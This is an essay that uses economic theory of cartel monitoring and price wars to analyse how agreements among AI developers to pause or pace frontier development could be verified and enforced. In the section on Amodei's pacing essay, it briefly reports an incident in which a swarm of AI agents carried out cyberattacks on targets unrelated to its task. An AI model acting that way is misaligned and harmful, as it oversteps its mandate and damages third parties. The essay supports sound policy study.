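# Cartel and oligopoly monitoring as a precedent for policing agreements among AI developers

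## Why agreements between rivals need policing

A cartel is a group of competing producers that agree to limit price competition, output, customers or product quality. This lets the members charge more than they could if they competed, and they share the extra profit. The best-known example is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose member governments set limits on how much crude oil each will pump. Many other cartels have been secret arrangements between companies, because most countries with a competition law forbid such agreements.

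All cartels share a weakness, which is that a member benefits from the high price whether or not it keeps to the agreement, and earns more if it does not. Cheating here means secretly breaking an agreement while appearing to keep it. For example, a producer might stand by the official price in public but give a large customer a private discount, or report one level of output and ship another. To last, a cartel therefore needs monitoring, which means collecting and checking evidence on whether members keep the agreement.

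In 2026 the same problem arose among the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some now openly discuss developer pacts, meaning agreements among AI developers to slow, limit or condition the development or release of models for safety. Morally, these pacts differ from cartels. A cartel restrains trade to profit its members at its customers' expense, whereas the backers of a developer pact claim that it would protect outsiders. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the risks at issue as catastrophic, diffuse and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. Felstead, who researches antitrust and AI, also wants conditions that stop such a pact from becoming cover for ordinary collusion, so the claim to protect outsiders needs to be checked case by case.

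Agreements among AI developers need policing even when the developers mean well. A developer that secretly keeps training while its rivals wait gains customers and a research lead, much as a secret price-cutter gains sales, while everyone bears the added danger. A cement producer that undercuts its cartel knows it is acting for profit, but a developer may break a pause in the sincere belief that it is helping the world. As Felstead points out, each developer may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep training.

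### What a cheater gains

The economist George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) made enforcement central to the study of collusion. Stigler took it as well established that a member who can secretly violate an agreement earns more than one who conforms, and he modeled how firms might infer such violations from the customers they lose. He could point to many conspiracies that secret price-cutting had destroyed, from the pools of the 1880s to the electrical equipment cases of his own day. He also recognized that conspiracies that keep price-cutting within bounds are less likely to be discovered. So although the known collapses are good evidence that members cheat, they don't reliably show how often cheating destroys an agreement.

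Economists now usually model the problem as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice period after period. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each member earns 10 per period while everyone keeps the agreement. A lone cheater earns 18, because it cuts its price slightly and takes business from rivals still charging the high price. Once the others find out, the agreement collapses for good and each firm then earns 4 per period.

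If the game lasted one period, every member would cheat, since 18 beats 10. What can hold a member back is the loss of later profits, and how much that loss weighs depends on the discount factor, written δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. A firm with δ = 0.8 treats 10 next period as worth 8 today. The two courses of action are then worth:

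- Keep the agreement: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- Cheat, with discovery after one period: 18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 10 ≥ 18(1 − δ) + 4δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 8/14 = 0.571.

The numerator is what a cheater gains per period before anyone notices, and the denominator is how far its profit drops once others notice.

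If the cheating stays hidden for four periods, the cheater collects 18 four times before the collapse, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.571, or δ ≥ 0.571^(1/4) = 0.869. Only the speed of detection has changed. The table shows the calculation and adds the case of a firm with δ = 0.8, for which keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

| Periods before discovery | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds | Value of cheating if δ = 0.8 (keeping it is worth 50) |
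|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 61.3 |

This firm does better by keeping the agreement if cheating is discovered within two periods, but it does better by cheating if discovery takes three or more. Slow detection can therefore undo an agreement that fast detection would sustain, even though every member wants it to last.

How long cheating can go undetected before the agreement fails depends heavily on what goes into δ. If interest at 10% a year were the only reason to discount the future, the agreement in the example would survive nearly six years of undetected cheating. But members also have to allow for the chance that the arrangement breaks up for an unrelated reason, such as a new entrant, a prosecution or a technology that transforms the market. Adding a 30% yearly chance of that cuts the tolerable delay to about 15 months.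 Detection therefore has to be fastest in industries where the present arrangement is least likely to last.

Members can also agree to a smaller price increase. Stigler argued that where detection is slow and incomplete, a conspiracy must either set its price not far above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting it, or confine itself to areas it can police. Suppose the members in the example settle for a lower price that pays 7 to a member who complies and 9 to a lone cheater, with 4 after a collapse as before. With a four-period delay, δ must then be at least (2/5)^(1/4) = 0.795, so the firm with δ = 0.8, which would have cheated on the ambitious agreement, complies with this one. Because of poor monitoring, the cartel gives up half of the extra profit it could have made.

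### Why members cannot sue

A business that suspects a partner of breaking a contract can normally go to court, demand the records and claim damages. Cartel members cannot do this where cartels are illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and judges do not enforce a contract that the law forbids. European Union law declares such agreements void. A member that sued for breach would also have to prove that the agreement existed, which is what prosecutors and overcharged customers need to show. Cartel members therefore have to detect, judge and punish cheating themselves.

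The law also deprives illegal cartels of their best means of enforcement. Stigler thought the method closest to ideal was to fix market shares, inspect each firm's output, and redistribute gains and losses by a formula. He noted that legal cartels used this method widely. Illegal cartels have reason to avoid it, because the payments and output records expose them.

Developers face a similar bind. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause effective, but would also establish that competitors had made a potentially unlawful agreement. The question has already led to a request for an antitrust waiver and, in September 2026, a lawsuit. Under a statute, the state would do the policing instead. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear,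 because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy.

### The pacts now under discussion

The plainest offer so far came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a 2026 essay that Felstead quotes, the company's Anthropic Institute discussed recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It described several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopping under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped. A credible pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

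That promise is conditional. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. Felstead compares this with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all developers to suspend training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that none did so because none could be confident the others would follow. But developers would also have had an incentive to continue whatever the others did, so the episode cannot show that verification alone would have been enough.

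Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the idea into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up the development of AI, and in a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and not a halt to training. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

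1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, from an organization such as the model-testing group METR. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of this are "legally challenging" and will need government support.
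3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the second step is a developer pact in the full sense. Embedded evaluators are a form of monitoring, which Amodei proposed to put in place before any pact exists. He called this step key to verifying any pacing commitment and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for anyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

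The November essay moved from agreement toward law. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and outlined legislation built on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them as follows, all for companies at or near the frontier only:

- Risk assessments each time a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as disclosure of serious incidents.
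- Mandatory testing by government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement: a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept pace.

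Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he insisted that compliance should not shield companies from liability for harm.

Anthropic also adopted some restraints on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, though it starts well short of the 60 to 90 days that Parekh says Amodei wants required by law. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's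 view that this is "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a breach hidden for a few months could gain a developer an entire lead over its rivals, and annual audits would come far too late to prevent it. Some breaches would also be harder to detect than others, since anyone can see a company release a model but only insiders can tell whether its researchers started using it on day 10 instead of day 15.

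Amodei hopes that rivals will copy a company's unilateral steps if those steps attract staff and customers, which he calls a race to the top. This has an advantage over an agreement, because nobody can cheat if nobody has promised anything. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that Anthropic also induces others to race by building ever stronger models in order to lead, and that its own practices remain badly inadequate. On that view, setting an example is too weak to replace an agreement.

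Several developers have signed only one arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. (The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave; an internal team that checks those controls; an independent external auditor or evaluator; and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

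The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Deadlines came only in December, after the signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board review, saying they "will aim" to hold it by that same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline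 for external auditor*.

None of the accord's reported terms slows any company down, so it at most loosely resembles the pacts that Anthropic and Amodei have in mind. Its auditors also differ from the monitors a cartel needs, because each company hires its own and the findings go to that company's board. A signatory would need another way to check whether the other five were complying.

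## Inferring secret cheating from shifts in business

A cartel member that cannot inspect its rivals' books can look for signs of cheating in its own sales records. If long-standing customers start to leave, a rival may have offered them a lower price. Stigler built his theory of collusion on this inference. He assumed that the firms in an industry want to collude and earn jointly what a monopolist would, and he attributed their frequent failure to the cost of policing an agreement. Where secret price cuts are too hard to detect, firms gain so little from an agreement that they may not make one.

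Most theories of oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers) before Stigler's started from an assumption about how each firm expects its rivals to react. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) explains that Stigler saw no reason to believe any of these assumptions. He wanted to deduce how firms behave from facts about the market, such as the number and size of its buyers.

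### How word of a price cut gets out

A firm that gives secret discounts depends on its customers to keep quiet. Let p be the probability that some rival hears of any one discount. If leaks are independent of each other, n discounts all stay secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so a rival learns of at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Even when p, the chance that rivals learn of a secret price cut to any one customer, is only 0.01, the chance of detection is 0.634 for cuts to 100 customers and 0.99996 for cuts to 1,000. A cheater that wins the same extra sales from a single large customer has only a 0.01 chance of being detected. Stigler therefore predicted that small buyers would pay the cartel's price while chain stores and industrial customers got secret discounts.

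Customers are an unreliable source of evidence about secret price cuts. A buyer may reveal a discount to get another seller to match it, but will learn to keep quiet if the discount disappears each time. Some buyers invent offers to test the sellers. An accused firm will deny cheating or blame a disobedient subordinate, and it can hide the discount in another term of the sale. Stigler concluded that firms have to watch where the business goes, because a price cut helps the cheater only if it moves customers. He defined perfect collusion as a state in which no buyer voluntarily changes sellers.

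Governments are the main exception, because many of them invite sealed bids and then open them in public, so every bidder sees what the others offered. A firm can't secretly undercut the others without bribing the purchasing officer. Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who report the prices offered to them fully and correctly. Opening bids in public helps keep government purchasing honest, but it can also help a cartel police its members. Stigler suggested that firms don't collude on all government sales because governments often buy too little of a product to repay the cost of colluding.

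He expected collusion to be weakest where the large buyers keep changing, as in construction. A company that commissions an office building may not commission another for decades, so it has no usual builder to switch from. Unless the bidding is open and to a fixed specification, the losing builders can't tell whether the winner cut its price.

### The customer-loss model

In most markets, some buyers are loyal and others switch sellers for minor reasons, so a firm that loses customers has to judge whether it lost more than chance would explain. Stigler modeled this with s sellers of equal size and N established buyers, leaving out buyers too small to be worth a secret discount. Here p is the probability that a buyer returns to its usual seller when nobody has cut prices.

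Take ten sellers, 100 buyers and p = 0.95. The calculation for one seller runs as follows:

1. The seller has ten established buyers and expects to lose half a customer per round of purchases, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of 0.689. It becomes suspicious when its losses exceed the average by one standard deviation, at 1.189 customers.
2. If those 1.189 customers scattered randomly among nine rivals, each rival would get 0.132 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.343. The seller suspects any rival that gets more than the sum of these, 0.475.
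3. In an ordinary round, a rival would pick up only 0.056 of the seller's customers. A cheater can therefore take an extra 0.419 without arousing suspicion, which is 4.2% of its own average sales of ten.

In general, the undetected gain from one rival, as a share of the cheater's average sales, is

[t(1 − p) + √(s(s − 2)(1 − p)(1 + t)/N)] / (s − 1), where t = √(ps/((1 − p)N)).

With two sellers and the same 100 buyers, the gain is 3.1%. The gain per rival is not much larger with ten sellers, at 4.2%, but the cheater can take customers from nine rivals at once, for a total of about 38%. The table gives this total for several cases, calculated by multiplying Stigler's figure per rival by the number of rivals.

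| Chance that a buyer returns | Established buyers | 2 sellers | 5 sellers | 10 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3.1% | 17.0% | 37.7% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 1.5% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 6.5% | 34.8% | 74.2% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 3.2% | 16.6% | 34.5% |

Cheating is easier to detect when customers are loyal and when there are many of them. With four times as many buyers, the undetected gain falls by roughly half, because chance matters less in a larger sample. The rows of the table therefore overstate the effect of adding sellers, since dividing 100 buyers among ten sellers instead of two also shrinks each seller's customer base from 50 to ten. With 500 buyers, each of the ten sellers would keep 50, and the total undetected gain would be 14.5% instead of 38%.

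Firms can also look for a rival that keeps suspiciously many of its own customers, though Stigler thought this would seldom be useful. A cheater may also win too many of the buyers who are new to the market. If new buyers arrive each year at a rate of 10% of the established ones, a cheater among ten sellers with 100 established buyers can gain 17% from them before its rivals, who share information, become suspicious. When new buyers are this common, they offer a cheater more than the customers of any single rival do, but less than the customers of all nine rivals combined. Stigler inferred that they offer more than rivals' customers do because he made only the first comparison.

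Rivals that pool their records can detect cheating on a smaller scale. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and p = 0.90, a cheater can gain 49% undetected if each rival watches alone, but only 28.5% if the nine rivals combine their figures. Pooling becomes expensive as more firms join, and the cheater may be one of the firms contributing figures. Pooling also requires contact, and Carlton and Peltzman note that frequent communication makes the cartel more likely to be caught, which is why members in the theory rely mainly on their own sales records.

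Carlton and Peltzman reduce the model to a game of dice. Sixty buyers each roll a die every week to choose among six sellers. Each seller averages ten sales a week but will often make fewer than eight by chance. Suppose a cheater takes a tenth of one seller's sales, or one sale a week. The victim would need about 33 weeks of records to distinguish this loss from chance by a common statistical standard, a shortfall of twice the standard error. With four sellers, a loss of a tenth would take about 20 weeks to detect. With six sellers and 30 buyers who each took two units, it would take about 67 weeks, because each roll would determine two sales.

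Carlton and Peltzman conclude from this that, in general, collusion is harder to sustain the more a firm's sales normally vary. Buyers therefore have a reason to spread their orders around and keep their prices secret. US trucking and railroad companies once had to charge published rates. Carlton and Peltzman report that since deregulation, most freight has moved at confidential prices that each customer negotiates.

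### Why fixed market shares work better

Stigler considered inferring cheating this way second best to fixing market shares, as many legal cartels did, with inspection of output and redistribution of gains and losses. A price-cutter normally profits by taking customers from rivals. If its share is fixed, it can sell more only when the whole industry does, and the members have already chosen the price that maximizes the industry's profit. This removes the incentive to cheat, so the cartel doesn't need to know what price each customer paid.

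The method depends on inspectors being able to measure output. Stigler made an exception for services, where he thought inspection might be costly or ineffective. He didn't elaborate, but presumably he meant that an inspector can count the tons of steel leaving a mill, while a consulting firm can put in extra hours for a favored client with no record outside its own timesheets.

Stigler's next choice was to assign each buyer to one seller. This removes the immediate reason to cut prices, but it creates friction when one member's customers triple their orders and another's halve theirs. It is also impractical where buyers come and go, and it obviously breaches the Sherman Act. Members of some cartels have inspected each other's accounts instead. Stigler considered this a limited safeguard, since there was "no substitute for obtaining the transaction prices from the buyers."

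Later theory supports his preference for redistribution. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) models firms that can see each other's sales but not each other's prices. Suppose two such firms agree to start a price war whenever either one's market share exceeds 70%. If one firm cuts its price slightly, its own share becomes more likely to pass 70%, and its rival's becomes less likely to by the same amount. The risk of a price war does not change, so the threat does not deter the price cut. The paper proves that in a broad class of such markets, when total demand is fixed, punishments that fall equally on all firms cannot sustain collusion. Collusion becomes possible if firms that sell too much compensate those that sell too little.

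Stigler also considered agreements on matters other than price, which are closer to what AI developers have in mind. For such an agreement to work, members must be able to recognize a policy as best for all of them and see when a rival breaches it. Rivals can see each other's advertising and product quality, but patent licensing terms are harder to observe. Stigler gave the direction of research as an example of a subject on which firms would struggle even to define a common policy.

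### The evidence

Stigler offered what he called fragments of evidence. In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 5% above average in cities with one evening paper and 5% below in cities with two. Among the cities with one evening paper, rates were 12% above average where it had no independent morning rival and 4% below where it had one. Among 345 AM radio stations in four Midwestern states, advertising rates were about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, but this effect was too imprecise to distinguish confidently from zero.

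He also ranked 17 industries by profitability and by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is higher when a few large firms dominate. More concentrated industries tended to be more profitable, but he saw no relationship among industries with an index below 0.25. He conceded that this pattern and the newspaper results would fit any theory in which competition increases with the number of firms.

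Stigler's data on steel bear more directly on secrecy. In 1939, buyers of eight steel products paid on average 0.9% to 8.8% less than the list price, depending on the product. Discounts were larger for products whose prices varied more among buyers, and Stigler read that variation as a sign of poor information. In his figures, discounts also tended to be smaller where production was more concentrated, as his theory implies, though he wrote the reverse, apparently by mistake. The government survey behind the data found that very large customers got bigger reductions than small ones. One very large customer, which bought over 2% of the country's hot- and cold-rolled sheets in 1940, refused to disclose its prices because it feared betraying its suppliers' confidence.

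Stigler judged the evidence fairly favorable but not strong, and hoped for better tests from the damage suits over the electrical equipment conspiracy. Carlton and Peltzman agree that he had not tested what was new in the theory. Economists already knew that concentration affects prices. He needed to show that collusion fails where price cuts are hard to detect. Concentration is also a poor test variable because it can be both a cause and a result of how firms compete.

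The paper nevertheless became a foundation of merger policy. Carlton and Peltzman trace its influence through the US merger guidelines of 1982, 1992 and 2010. The 1992 version broke coordination down into reaching terms, detecting deviations and punishing them. Carlton and Peltzman also suspect that William Baxter, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, adopted the Herfindahl index in 1982 because he admired Stigler. Stigler had derived the index as a measure of how easily firms can detect cheating, but had not shown that prices depend on it.

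### Weak points in the test

Stigler said little about what happens to a cheater once its rivals know. He assumed that exposed price cuts would tend to disappear because the other members would match them. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, show why matching alone does not deter cheating. A firm that cuts its price slightly can win a great deal of business before anyone reacts, and once the others match the cut, it loses only the small amount by which everyone's price has fallen.

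Under a harsher punishment, a detected cheater never earns a profit again. Kaplow and Shapiro calculate that if cheating raises a firm's sales by a fraction g for one period, and rivals notice with probability θ, the agreement holds only when the discount factor δ exceeds g/(θ + g). If cheating doubles the firm's sales, g is 1, and δ must exceed 0.5 when detection is certain and 0.8 when the chance of detection is one in four.

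Below Stigler's thresholds, the chance of detection is zero by definition. The minimum δ is then 1, so no firm is patient enough to resist cheating. A member that knows its rivals' rule can take customers up to the limit every round. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that a cheater may undercut for only some customers to make detection less likely. Stigler's percentages are therefore best read as the amount of cheating that a cartel has to tolerate. If all ten members in the example cheated up to the limit, they would mostly take each other's customers and end up with much the same sales at lower prices.

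A cartel could respond with a stricter threshold, but even Stigler's would lead it to accuse many innocent firms. He chose one standard deviation for convenience and put the chance of exceeding it at about 30%, or about 10% for both steps of the test together. Those figures include unusually low losses as well as high ones, and for high losses alone a normal distribution gives 16% and 2.5%.

Even the corrected figures are too low when customers are few, because a firm can lose only whole customers, not 1.189 of them. In the ten-seller example, a seller becomes suspicious when it loses two customers, and any rival that has gained even one of them looks guilty. Each seller will lose at least two of its ten buyers by chance in 8.6% of rounds. If the sellers' losses are independent, at least one of the ten will have reason to accuse an innocent rival in about 59% of rounds. Waiting until a seller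 has lost three customers cuts this to about 11%, but it also lets a cheater take up to two customers from a rival without arousing suspicion.

Carlton and Peltzman observe that a firm that is too quick to infer cheating may set off a costly price war. Stigler's theory does not include price wars that start by mistake. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, later built a model in which such wars recur even when every member keeps the agreement.

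## Punishing when nobody knows who cheated

In Green and Porter's model, the firms in a cartel sell a uniform product at a single market price. Each firm chooses its own output and never learns what the others produced. All of them see the price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. When the price falls, they can't tell whether demand was weak or a firm overproduced, and they can't identify which firm might have done so.

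They therefore adopt a trigger strategy, a rule by which all members stop cooperating for a time once a shared signal crosses a set level:

1. Each member starts by producing its share of a restricted total, which keeps the price high.
2. After every period, the members compare the market price with a trigger price that they chose in advance. If the price is at or above the trigger, they carry on.
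3. If the price is below the trigger, a price war starts. For a fixed number of periods, every member produces as much as it would without any agreement.
4. When the time is up, they all return to the restricted output, whatever the price did during the war.

A member that overproduces sells more today, but it also lowers the price, which makes a price war more likely. The members set the rule so that the extra profit each would make from producing slightly more equals the added chance of a price war times what the war would cost that member. Nobody then cheats, so every price war in the model starts because weak demand has pushed the price below the trigger.

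The members can also work out that nobody had a reason to cheat, so a low price only shows that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, overproducing would carry no risk and everyone would do it. During the war, no member can gain by cutting its output alone, since high output is its best response to the others' high output. They could all gain by ending the war together, but Glenn Ellison, an economist who teaches the model at MIT, points out that they have to commit beforehand not to.

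This changed how economists interpret price wars. Green and Porter argued that recurring wars may be part of what keeps a cartel going. Before then, a sharp fall in prices followed by a sharp recovery looked like a cartel collapsing and forming again, and some people concluded that enforcers could leave such industries alone because competition was already undermining the cartels.

### Choosing the length of the war and the trigger

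Ellison teaches a simpler version, from a textbook by Jean Tirole, in which two suppliers compete for one business customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the customer places an order in 90% of periods. At the cartel price, an order brings 20 in profit, which the suppliers split equally. A supplier that secretly undercuts takes the whole order and earns just under 20. Its rival sells nothing, which also happens when the customer doesn't order. The suppliers agree that whenever either of them sells nothing, both will charge no more than cost for the next T periods.

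Let V be the value of keeping the agreement, and let both suppliers have a discount factor of 0.9. Then

V = 0.9 × (10 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × 0.9^(T+1) × V.

The first term covers a period with an order, after which cooperation continues. The second covers a period without an order, after which the suppliers go through a war before they get V again. A supplier that cheats once expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 now and then a guaranteed war, for a total of 18 + 0.9^(T+1) × V.

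| Length of war (periods) | Value of complying | Value of cheating once | Share of time at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 9% |
| 2 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 17% |
| 5 | 65.8 | 52.9 | 33% |
| Unlimited | 47.4 | 18.0 | All of it, after the first false alarm |

A one-period price war is too short to deter cheating. Two periods are enough, and a longer war would only increase the losses from false alarms. With a two-period war, the agreement is worth 76.9 to each supplier, compared with 90 if the suppliers could trust each other.

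Noisier evidence quickly increases this loss. If the customer skips 30% of periods, the shortest price war that deters cheating lasts four periods, the suppliers spend more than half their time at war, and the agreement is worth 36 instead of 70. If the customer skips 45% of periods, no price war of any length deters cheating.

Members that watch a market price must also choose how far it may fall before they react. Suppose the monthly price averages 100 when everyone complies and 95 when one member cheats, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A member gains 15 by cheating for a month, and for simplicity this is the only way to cheat. The table assumes that the price is normally distributed.

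| Trigger price | Chance of war if all comply | Chance of war if one cheats | What a war must cost each member to deter cheating | Average monthly cost of false alarms to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 100 | 15.9 |
| 85 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 163 | 10.9 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 340 | 7.7 |

With a lower trigger, a cheater is less likely to set off a war, so the war has to be harsher to deter cheating. But wars are then so rare that members lose less overall. Members can lower the trigger only so far, because a war can't cost a member more than the future profit it expects from the agreement. Impatient members, who care little about that profit, have to use a sensitive trigger and accept frequent wars.

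Setting a price below the monopoly level, as Stigler suggested, also makes cheating easier to deter, and a small cut barely reduces the cartel's profit.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought their model fitted the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Ellison explains in another lecture that cartels were still legal at the time, and that the organizer, Albert Fink, announced the official rate. Fink also hired people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much each railroad carried, but couldn't see whether a railroad was giving shippers secret discounts.

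Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined 328 weeks of data on a railroad cartel from 1880 to 1886, covering the official rate, the quantity of grain shipped and whether the Great Lakes were open. When the lakes were open, ships took some of the grain, which reduced demand for rail. Porter estimated a demand curve together with a pricing equation that allowed for either cooperation or price war. He first classified the weeks using trade press reports of price wars. He also classified them without those reports, treating the state of the cartel as unknown and inferring it from whichever behavior best explained each week's price and quantity.

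Porter estimated that cooperation raised prices by about 46% using the press reports, and by 72% using the inferred classification. Under the inferred classification, rates averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars, which took up 28% of all weeks. This classification also explained much more of the variation in the data, though part of that improvement is automatic because the method uses prices to sort the weeks. The start of the first war is just as persuasive, because the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in one week, and the cost of hauling grain can't have halved that fast.

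Porter rejected the hypothesis that shifts in demand and costs alone explained the data. His result shows that the railroads switched between two ways of pricing, but a cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also do that. To tell whether the price wars were punishments or collapses of the cartel, we need to know what happened just before them.

*Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) models the chance of a price war as depending on whether the cartel was cooperating the week before and on suspicious patterns in traffic. Ellison estimated that a cooperative week had a 97% chance of being followed by another, and that a price war had a 7% chance of ending in any given week. These estimates imply that cooperation lasted about 38 weeks on average and price wars about 14.

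Ellison also resolved a puzzle in Porter's results. Porter had estimated that a 1% rise in the rate would reduce the railroads' traffic by only 0.8%, which meant the cartel could have profited by charging more. Ellison accounted for the similarity in demand from one week to the next and estimated a 1.8% reduction instead, which implied that the cooperative rate was close to what a monopolist would have charged.

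The evidence on what caused the price wars is weaker. Wars seemed more likely to begin after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain or total traffic had been unusually heavy. Either could be a sign of secret discounts, and in the theory such signs trigger wars, but both effects were only marginally significant. They were also too small to deter cheating. A railroad that cheated to win another 10% of the market would have raised the chance of a war by only a few percentage points, so it would still have profited.

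Ellison offers two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to start wars, in which case the railroads had reason to cheat and probably did. In some weeks traffic was unusually heavy for the official rate, which suggests secret discounts. Alternatively, Fink may have reacted to better evidence than Ellison's variables capture. The data contain only eight to 11 wars and record official rates rather than what shippers paid, so they can't show which explanation is right. If the railroads did cheat, this cartel was closer to Stigler's model, in which there are cheaters to catch, than to Green and Porter's, in which nobody cheats.

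Other research points to causes outside the cartel. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, traced the unstable periods to unexpected shocks in the commodity market. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* links cuts in the official rate to the approaching opening of the lakes, unexpected changes in demand, and the entry of new firms. Unexpected shocks could have caused false alarms, but the opening of the lakes doesn't fit that explanation because every member could see it coming.

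The railroads were also an awkward test of Green and Porter's theory because they knew each other's traffic but not each other's prices, whereas the theory assumes that members see the market price but not each other's output. Harrington and Skrzypacz proved that equal punishments fail when members have the railroads' kind of information and total demand is fixed. Demand for rail freight varied, so the proof doesn't rule out Green and Porter's account. But it does raise the question of why a cartel with separate figures for each member would have relied on general price wars.

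### When frequent checks do harm

Faster checks always help if members can see exactly what the others do, but they can do harm when the evidence is noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter time before members can change their actions, and a shorter delay before they receive information. These have the same effect when monitoring is perfect but different effects when it is imperfect, and in that case giving members information later or less often can make cooperation easier.

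The cartel with a trigger price of 90 shows why. Its members set their output and check the price once a month, a war costs each of them 100, and a false alarm occurs in 16% of months. Suppose they do both weekly instead. A cheater then gains only a quarter as much before the next check, so a smaller added risk of war will deter it. But a weekly average price varies more by chance than a monthly one. The trigger that still deters cheating produces false alarms in 6.4% of weeks, so the chance that a false alarm starts a war within a month rises from 16% to 23%. With daily checks, it rises to 47%.

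Checking too seldom also fails to deter cheating. If the members set output for two months at a time, a cheater gains 30 before the first check. To deter this, cheating would have to raise the chance of a war by 30 percentage points, but even with the best trigger it raises it by only 28. The best interval is between checking too often and checking too seldom.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* explains why members who see the price every day can't sustain an agreement by judging each other on the monthly average. After two weeks of high prices, a price war has become unlikely, so a member can safely overproduce for the rest of the month. After two weeks of low prices, each member expects the others to help pull the average back up. Because members foresee both situations, they overproduce from the first day. Monthly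 figures therefore help only if members can't see the data earlier or can't act on it. If members can secretly arrange to react faster, each has a reason to do so, and the agreement collapses when they all do.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that collusion between two firms becomes impossible as the time between adjustments shrinks toward zero, under three conditions:

- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden revealing events.
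- Firms can react to it quickly.
- The information depends only on the firms' total output, and so does not show who produced what.

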